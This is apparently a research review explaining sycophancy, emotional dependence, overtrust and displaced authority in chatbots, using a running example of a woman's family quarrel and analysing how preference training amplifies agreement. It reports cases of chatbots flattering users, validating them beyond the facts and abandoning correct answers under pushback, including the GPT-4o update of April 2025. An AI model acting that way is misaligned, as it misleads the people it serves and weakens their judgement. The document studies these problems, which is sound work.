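# Sycophancy, emotional dependence, overtrust and displaced epistemic authority in human-like AI

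## What the four harms are

Anthropomorphic AI is AI whose behaviour or presentation encourages people to treat it as having a human-like mind, feelings or personality. The main examples today are chatbots, which converse in fluent everyday language, call themselves "I" and adapt their tone to the user's mood. Researchers associate four harms with such systems: sycophancy, emotional dependence, overtrust and the displacement of epistemic authority. All four can occur in the same conversation, and people often conflate them in public discussion.

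Anthropomorphism is the user's act of attributing human-like mental states to a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, which is the names, voices, faces and emotional language that developers deliberately add. Either can occur without the other, since a user may see a friend in a plain text chatbot or treat one with a name and a warm voice as just a tool.

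### A quarrel with a sister

Suppose a woman named Nora falls out with her sister, who manages their mother's money and has sold their mother's car without Nora's agreement. Nora describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was right. The chatbot answers that Nora was. She returns the next evening with more details, and keeps returning for several weeks.

Nora mentions that she ignored two messages from her sister about the car, which weakens her case. A frank friend would bring that up, but the chatbot passes over it, calls her hurt completely understandable and describes the sale as a betrayal. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. More specifically, it is social sycophancy, which protects the user's self-image or approves the user's conduct. It can occur where there is no factual claim to get wrong,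 as here, since whether the sale was a betrayal is a matter of judgment.

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or daily functioning, with distress when it is unavailable or changed. By the third week, Nora opens the chat whenever she is upset, sleeps badly if she hasn't opened it, and panics when the service goes down one night. Questionnaires include fairly direct items about this dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, highlights one: "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots".

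Overtrust is relying on a system more than its accuracy on the task warrants. Nora reads in one reply that the law required her sister to get her consent before the sale. This is false in her case, but she repeats it in an angry email without checking. The task matters because the same chatbot might be excellent at explaining a bank statement and poor at working out the motives of a woman whom only Nora has described.

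Nora would once have asked her aunt, who has known both sisters all their lives, or a lawyer, or she would have slept on it. Each of these had some epistemic authority for her. A source has epistemic authority when a person accepts its word instead of working the matter out alone. Displacement is the shift of that authority from experts, friends, institutions or the user's own judgement to an AI system. When her aunt finally tells her that she has been unfair, Nora types the remark into the chat and relies on the reply.

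Sycophancy is the only one of the four harms that is a behavior of the system. A researcher can measure it without studying users, by sending a model a thousand versions of Nora's story and reading the answers. Emotional dependence and overtrust are states of the user, so researchers have to study people to measure them, and two people may react to identical replies in opposite ways. Displaced epistemic authority is a change in whom the user consults. Researchers can detect it only if they know whom Nora would have asked otherwise, and chat records rarely contain that information.

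Each of the four harms can occur without the others. Nora could depend emotionally on a chatbot that argued with her every night, and she could overtrust a blunt one. Some questionnaires already measure such things separately. The scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) has one group of items on relying on the system for decisions and another on treating it as a companion.

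### When reliance becomes a harm

People rely on friends, grow attached to them and defer to doctors, mostly to their benefit. Doing the same with a chatbot counts as harm only if some further condition is met, and researchers have tried to specify that condition.

Overtrust is fairly simple to define. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that research on AI-assisted decisions treats overreliance as going along with a mistaken or damaging answer. Comfort has no correct answer to compare against, and a limit by quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. They therefore look at the character of the reliance. They consider turning to an AI for emotional support "not inherently problematic", but say it becomes overreliance as it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or takes away the person's autonomy. A month of nightly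 chats would not by itself make Nora overreliant, but being unable to stop or dropping her friends would.

Nguyen and colleagues also distinguished reliance from its consequences and looked for each in 114 conversations donated by 110 adults. The adults used Character.AI or Replika, which offer companion chatbots that people turn to mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Annotators found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. The 10.5% may well be too low, since much harm would happen outside the chat. Even so, counting every sign of reliance as harm would greatly overstate the problem.

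Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of deference in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They consider deference harmful when it leads a person to false beliefs about reality, to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or to actions that go against their values. Their grading scales start at levels well below harm. A mildly attached user has a pleasant routine with the AI but does not depend on it for self-worth, while a severely attached user no longer knows who they are without it. In mild deference, the user treats the system as the expert on one subject, and in severe deference, the user submits to it completely.

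By this standard, Nora is harmed if she ends up believing something untrue about her sister or sends a letter that she later feels is not her own, but not simply by asking the chatbot something, whatever it is. The standard is sensible but hard to apply because it depends on what Nora really values, which a transcript seldom shows. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for harm and only sometimes harm itself.

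Likewise, displaced authority is not always harmful. If the aunt knows nothing about the law, Nora is better informed when she relies on a chatbot that gets it right. The shift hurts her when the chatbot is less reliable than the aunt on the question she is asking, or when she loses the people and habits that would have let her notice a mistake.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a four-week trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for emotional support, company or social contact. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have done so.

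Few of them had gone looking for an artificial friend. Of the people who reported such use, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT and 5% a product built for companionship, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. Nora, who probably installed her chatbot for help with work or recipes, is closer to the typical case than someone with a Replika partner.

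Other surveys give quite different numbers, largely because they ask different questions. In February 2026, 10% of US adults reported ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report 31% for personal and emotional support, but only among regular users.

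*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. A tenth of US adults seems a fair estimate of how many knowingly seek emotional support from a chatbot. Estimates of a quarter to a third include a good deal of lighter use.

The same American survey suggests that Nora's question is common. Of the people it counted as companion users, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships, and 35% had noticed their chatbot agreeing with them too much. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

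### What a language model is

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which calculates how likely each word or word-piece in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers that the calculation depends on.

Sharma and colleagues outline several stages of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's numbers until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given Nora's question, it might continue with three more questions in the style of an advice column. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model further on narrower material, such as examples of good replies.

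Preference training, a central part of fine-tuning, moves the model towards answers that are rated more highly by people or by a second model that predicts their preferences. Developers train this second model, called a reward model or preference model, on human comparisons between pairs of answers, and it can then score far more answers than people could read. Companies now also generate training examples from written statements of how the model should behave, though human feedback remains central.

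The model's only information about the quarrel is the text it is given, so it has only Nora's description of her sister. Any continuity from one evening to the next comes from the product, which can store earlier conversations and feed parts of them back to the model as text.

### What the word "sycophancy" covers

The definition of sycophancy given above is workable, but researchers have not agreed on one. Dictionaries describe a sycophant as someone who offers insincere praise to the powerful out of self-interest. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive and define sycophancy by behaviour, but they disagree about which behaviour counts. The first experiments looked at agreement with users on questions that had a correct answer. Later researchers wanted to study opinions and personal advice, which have no correct answer, so they needed a different standard. Some asked whether a model moves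 towards the user's view further than the evidence justifies. Others compared its replies with what human advisers wrote.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours into eight categories. An answer can favour the user's position, on either a checkable claim or a matter of opinion, or it can favour the user as a person, through either their traits or their emotions. It can do each of these openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table illustrates each category with Nora's quarrel and gives the number of papers that covered it. A paper can count in more than one category.

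| What the answer favours | Openly | Through tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Drops a correct account of the law when Nora objects (44 papers) | Builds on her mistaken date for the sale without correcting it (11) |
| An opinion | Declares the sister wrong because Nora thinks so (30) | Lists only the considerations on Nora's side (16) |
| The user's traits | Praises Nora as unusually fair-minded (12) | Judges her draft letter by a lower standard (1) |
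| The user's emotions | Calls her anger justified whatever its cause (11) | Leaves out criticism that might upset her (5) |

Research has concentrated on the top left, where the answer can be checked and the surrender is obvious. Most of what happens to Nora belongs further down or to the right.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, all with at least one relevant publication, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Abandoning a correct position after the user pushes back had the highest average rating, at 2.13. Shifting to match the user's stance on an interpersonal conflict, which closely matches Nora's case, averaged 1.34. Leaving out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39, and ratings of it varied widely. Experts are therefore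 divided on whether the chatbot is being sycophantic when it passes over the two ignored messages.

The experts were deeply divided. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistic for agreement between raters was 0.184 for a single expert's ratings, meaning that differences between the behaviours accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. The rest came from differences between the experts and from noise. The statistic rises to 0.960 for the average over all 106 experts, but that increase comes entirely from averaging over so many people and does not show consensus.

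Experts recognised favouritism towards a user's position about equally well whether it was open (1.13 on average) or subtle (1.20). When the favouritism was towards the user as a person, they recognised open flattery and validation about as well (1.15) but rated the subtle forms close to neutral (0.14). This contrast is less secure than the general disagreement because it rests on 24 items and lost statistical significance when Ye and colleagues recoded all the negative ratings as zero.

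Two tests of "sycophancy" may have little in common. SycEval tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a factual answer, and Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested. Gemini was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in replies to people seeking advice. Both results could be correct. A company's report of a drop in sycophancy is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the behaviour measured, and a training method that stops a model from giving way on facts may not reduce its flattery.

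Some writers extend the word "sycophancy" further, to cover what happens to the user. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes a pattern of pursuing human approval and lists emotional dependence, delusional thinking and financial loss among its harms. Several US state bills define sycophancy by its effect on the user's autonomy or decisions. That may suit legislators, but it makes harm part of the definition, so nobody can ask separately whether a chatbot's agreement impaired Nora's judgement.

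## How human-like behaviour changes what people believe about a chatbot

Nora knows that the chatbot is a computer program. Asked in a survey whether it had feelings, she would probably say no, or hardly any. She still thanks it, apologises when she has been short with it, and feels better when it tells her that it is sorry about her sister. Even so, she may not believe at any level that it is a person, and such a belief may not be what puts her at risk.

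### From cue to mind

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that users credited his program ELIZA with understanding, though it had no grasp of the subject. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning them back as questions. Weizenbaum wrote that it showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

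The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think that modern chatbots differ from ELIZA, because the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a large language model. Freire and colleagues answer that a more convincing chatbot could just make the ELIZA effect stronger. They seem right on this point, because how long an impression lasts is weak evidence of whether it is true.

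*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes anthropomorphism as an inference that draws on whatever knowledge comes most easily to mind, which for people is knowledge about people. When something in a chatbot's behaviour resembles a person, the user fills in the rest by analogy. For example, a user who reads "I'm sorry" infers that the chatbot can feel sorry. The wish to make sense of something unfamiliar and the wish for company both strengthen the inference. Evolution may also have favoured this error, since mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the reverse.

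Language is an especially strong cue because, until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues call the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They also mention personalisation that resembles memory. When Nora's chatbot brings up her mother's car unprompted, it seems to have been thinking about her.

Developers add some human-like cues on purpose. Others come from the training text, which is full of first-hand accounts of human experience, and from the form of the conversation. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) points to chatbots that paraphrase the user's last message, ask follow-up questions and offer affirmation. These behaviours make separate outputs feel like one side of a shared conversation, and the user supplies any missing context.

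The effect of a human-like cue depends on which other cues accompany it. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, and helped only when combined with verbal cues or signs of a human identity.

Some of the influence comes from outside the chatbot. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. They report that the companion framing affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models. This fits Maeda and Stark's argument in *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance* (2025) that developers, designers, users, culture and institutions all help to "animate" a chatbot into a social agent. If they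 are right, rules aimed at only one of these influences will leave much of the effect in place.

### Thinking and feeling

Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean attributing mental capacities to something. These attributions tend to fall along two dimensions. Agency covers thinking, planning and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and fear. Perceptions of the two can differ, as when most people credit a baby with a great deal of experience and very little agency.

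People surveyed about ChatGPT credited it with much more intelligence than feeling. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate it from 1 to 100 on twenty mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for capacities such as reasoning, memory and planning, which they group as "intelligence", and 12 for forms of experience such as happiness, fear and guilt. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible rating. The rest allowed for at least some consciousness, but the median rating was only 6.

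Different behaviours also affect different judgements. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to a version of Google's Gemini and rate it on seven-point scales. For about half of the participants, the researchers used written instructions to vary the chatbot's warmth and competence, each at three levels. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). The table shows how much the average rating changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

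| Trait | Seems human-like | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect |

Warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, while competence had the largest effect on how much people trusted it. Sharing the user's feelings had no detectable effect on trust. The competence result needs some caution because the least competent chatbot was instructed to perform badly, and nearly all of the gain in trust came from moving from that level to the middle one. Moving from the middle level to the highest added only 0.34. Most participants were also young, with an average age of 21.

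### Does seeming human create trust?

Many writers on AI ethics assume that human-like behaviour changes what people believe about a chatbot. Older research on robots and self-driving cars gives this assumption some support, but the evidence for language models is much more mixed.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two human-like cues on 2,165 US adults. Each participant asked a simulated chatbot the same twenty questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, and received the same answers. All participants saw the answers on screen, and some also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. The chatbot introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

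The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about 0.7 points on a score out of 25. People also rated the spoken answers as more accurate, although the words were identical. But the voice did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, which looks more like noise or a quirk of the questions than a general effect. The test of "I" was also weak, because the word appeared only in a stock opening that people may have skipped. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for voice and "I" among 1,530 adults. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the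 system less human-like and trusted it less than older people did.

In the 2024 experiment, people who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. This correlation does not clearly support the common claim, because one of the five items in the human-likeness score was competence, and people trust a system more if they think it is competent.

Colombatto and colleagues separated these judgements and measured behaviour as well as opinion. Their participants answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve.

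Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. The coefficient was 0.31, which means someone who rated its intelligence 30 points higher would take its advice roughly nine percentage points more often. People who credited it with more feeling took slightly less of its advice. The coefficient was −1.04, but its size is very uncertain (95% interval −2.04 to −0.04), and they describe the relationship as weak. Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness correlated at −0.10 with taking its advice. That is too small to establish a negative link, but the data were strong evidence against a positive one.

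People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they didn't act on that trust. Studies that measure trust only by questionnaire may therefore overstate the danger of human-likeness, at least on questions of fact.

Nora's question is not mainly factual. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence when people want advice about relationships or mental health. Kadambi and colleagues included relationship advice among their four topics and found that topic explained little of the variation in ratings. But each half of their experiment had only about fourteen people per topic, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is still unclear whether Nora would defer more to a chatbot that seemed to feel for her.

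### Closeness without a mistake

Attachment follows a different pattern. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 492 university students. The students exchanged answers with a partner in a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model told to answer as six invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles.

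In the first experiment, everyone believed their partner was human. When the questions were personal, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with real people, a small effect that accounted for about 3% of the variation. With small talk, closeness was higher with real people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI probably scored higher on personal questions because it disclosed more. About 38% of its words concerned the self, emotions or social life, compared with 32% for the human partners. It could disclose without risk because the lives it described were made up.

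The second experiment used only personal questions and added groups who believed they were talking to an AI. The AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and people wrote answers about 8% shorter. The article's full title ends with "but only when labelled as human", which claims more than the data support. If the AI's advantage depended on the label, the gap between AI and human partners should have differed between the two labels, but the test for that difference was not significant (p = 0.155).

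More important for Nora, closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation when people believed that their partner was an AI. A single session with a scripted partner is very different from months of nightly chats, and the AI in this experiment had a human biography that most chatbots lack. But ethnographers found a similar pattern in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, where regular users knew both that the chatbot was not "real" and that the feelings it gave them were genuine.

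### The argument from autonomy

Some philosophers think that human-like chatbots wrong their users even when nothing else goes badly. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argues this for chatbots that do not reveal what they are. The argument has roughly three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots write so much like people that a user who gets no warning can reasonably take one for a human. Marchegiani cites a 2023 study in which users told the two apart only 60% of the time.
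2. Such a user has a false belief about who or what is on the other side.
3. False beliefs undermine a person's autonomy.
4. So failing to disclose a chatbot diminishes its users' autonomy.

The third premise should cover only false beliefs that affect what people choose to do, since many false beliefs don't affect their autonomy. When people aren't told they are talking to a chatbot, their mistake often will affect their choices. If Nora confided in a chatbot that she took to be a human counsellor, she would have agreed to something quite different from what she got. Kleinert and colleagues' first experiment suggests that she might even have felt closer to the chatbot than to a human.

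Nora's actual chatbot is open about being an AI. To extend the argument to her, we have to replace the belief that it is human with another false belief, such as that it understands or cares about her. The extended argument is weakest here, because it isn't clear that most users believe this. An average of 12 out of 100 for feelings doesn't suggest a widespread delusion. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) instead treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. A reader can cry over a novel without believing the heroine exists, and Nora may be doing something similar when she thanks a program.

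One reply is that people's stated beliefs may be a poor guide to how they react. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review finding that users attribute beliefs, intentions and goals even to systems that they acknowledge do not have them. But if people react this way despite holding the correct belief, then a false belief is not what reduces their autonomy. The objection becomes closer to the one against manipulative advertising, which can work on people who know what it is. A notice that the chatbot is an AI would do little to prevent this kind of influence.

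The other reply is that a minority of users differ from the average. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often used social AI applications such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, while how often people used ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. Either companion apps encourage the belief that chatbots are conscious, or people who already hold it seek out those apps. Either way, the extended argument would apply best to a fairly small group, possibly the users who could be harmed most.

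### Which harms need a human-like chatbot

Sycophancy is a behaviour of the system, so it doesn't require the user to believe anything about the chatbot. It does require language. A plain tool can confirm a wrong figure, but it can't tell a user that her anger reflects well on her. Whether praise has more effect when it seems to come from a mind is a separate question.

Overtrust would arise without any human-likeness. People follow faulty satellite navigation, for example, without believing it has feelings. Overtrust seems to depend on apparent competence, so a chatbot's fluency is a problem even for users who see it purely as a machine, because good writing looks like evidence of knowledge. Cohn and colleagues' experiments with voice show that a human-like cue can add to the effect, but only modestly. Even with plain text alone, people can slip into accepting answers without scrutiny, which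 some researchers call cognitive surrender.

Of the four problems, emotional dependence most plausibly requires human-like behaviour, but it does not require a false belief about what the chatbot is. Disclosure, warmth and attention can create closeness even in people who know they are talking to a chatbot, and trials of relationship-seeking chatbots test how much closeness develops over weeks.

How much human-like behaviour contributes to displacing an authority depends on whose authority it is. A search engine could take over from the lawyer, and for many people it did so long ago. Nora's aunt is harder to replace with a plain tool, because Nora went to her for conversation as well as information. If a developer removed the chatbot's warmth and expressions of sympathy, Nora might go back to her aunt, but she would probably still believe what the chatbot told her about the law.

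## How training makes chatbots agree with their users

A chatbot can learn to take a user's side even if its developer never instructs it to. People often rate agreement highly, and preference training can exaggerate differences in what people prefer, so even a slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Friendly example replies, an automated judge's scoring rules or a stored profile of the user can also make a model more agreeable.

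### From ratings to rewards

Suppose a rater must choose between two replies to Nora's account of the quarrel. Reply A calls the sale of the car a betrayal. Reply B says that her sister should have asked first, but that Nora also ignored two messages about it. Developers collect many thousands of such choices for all sorts of messages.

The reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a number, called its reward. The usual way to turn rewards into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

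P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, raters pick each reply half the time. If A's reward is 0.5 higher, they pick A 62% of the time. Training infers the rewards from raters' choices, so if raters pick the flattering reply 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the other reply.

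The formula does not include a rater's reason for choosing a reply. Some raters may pick A because it is kind, others because it is well written, and others because they would like to hear it themselves, but each of these choices raises A's reward in the same way.

### From rewards to behaviour

Next, developers adjust the chatbot itself so that its replies earn higher rewards. They usually limit how far it can move, because a model that chases reward too hard may find strange replies that score well and are useless. The limit takes the form of a penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their original values. A number called β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. At the best balance between reward and penalty, the following holds for every possible reply:

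new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the actual probabilities, one divides by the total so that they add up to 100%.

The formula is easy to derive when there are only two replies, A and B. Let q be the old probability of A and p the new one. As p increases, the average reward rises at the rate r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises at the rate β × [ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(q/(1−q))], which is β times the change in the log-odds of A. The best p is where the two rates are equal, so the log-odds of A change by the reward gap divided by β.

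In Nora's case, the gap is 0.5. If β is 0.25, the log-odds of the flattering reply rise by 2, which multiplies its odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that was equally likely to write either reply now writes the flattering one 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 62% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on β and on the starting point.

| β | Flattering reply starts at 50% | Flattering reply starts at 10% |
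|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |

If the starting odds are equal, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split when β is 1 and exaggerates their preference when β is lower. These numbers are illustrative, and real training only approximates the formula.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the same analysis works for all possible replies at once. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common name for this kind of training.) They prove that training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than correcting ones. By the same result, training makes the model less sycophantic if raters reliably reward corrections. If a model almost never endorses a particular falsehood, training changes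 this little unless the pressure is very strong, because there are hardly any agreeing replies to make more likely.

Whether training makes a chatbot more agreeable depends on more than how often raters prefer agreeable replies. Under gentle training, a few agreeable replies that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many that they narrowly prefer. Under strong training, the replies with the highest rewards dominate, so a few exceptionally persuasive flattering replies could matter more than the average.

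### What raters prefer

The mathematics shows how training could amplify a preference for agreement, but not whether raters have one. The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They first showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic in several ways. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

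To test whether raters had encouraged chatbots to agree with users, researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a preferred reply, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify small preferences. The amount depends on β, which sets the penalty for departing from the original model. With a β of 0.25, a 56% preference for one of two equally likely replies would raise its share to 72%.

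Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception and for replies correcting it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, since each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's message, so some of their errors probably came from being fooled rather than from enjoying agreement.

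Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the chatbot was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

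Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as their theory predicts. A reward model that scores corrections higher on most questions can therefore still train a chatbot to agree with a substantial minority of errors.

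*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent analysis by researchers at Meta, casts doubt on the idea that raters simply like agreement. It examined three large sets of human comparisons and checked whether each user's claim was valid. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one more often than it was the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third.

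Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right, but people also preferred agreement in some cases where the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the category closest to Nora's, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in favour in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points against agreement.

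Who does the rating and what they are rating therefore seem to matter a lot. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, since people who share a misconception tend to reward it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the three sets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also analysed the comparisons without training a chatbot on them, so they did not test how much sycophancy each set would produce. Even a modest preference is enough to cause a problem if training amplifies it.

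### When an AI does the rating

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from written rules or other AI systems could avoid the biases of human raters. In this approach, a language model scores replies according to written instructions, called a rubric. This helps only if the rubric does not reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with twenty values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A version of Claude wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics still rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

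They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that followed one of these rubrics or a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained for the twenty values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at about six points.

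Three points is a small difference, and the researchers had deliberately picked values that seemed likely to produce one. When they picked twenty values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that this mistake is easy to make, since "be supportive" is a natural thing to ask of a chatbot, but not how often companies make it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training making a chatbot too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained of constant flattery. The company said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

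OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, a few days later, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

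This account fits the mathematics well. If the total reward is a sum of several signals, adding one that favours agreement widens the reward gap between a flattering reply and a frank one, and training then magnifies the gap. A thumbs-up also comes from the person the chatbot has just agreed with. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is hard to say how much the feedback buttons contributed.

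The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' approval, and training on much the same thing had caused the problem.

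### Training for warmth

A chatbot can become more sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to sound friendlier, then tested whether they made more mistakes.

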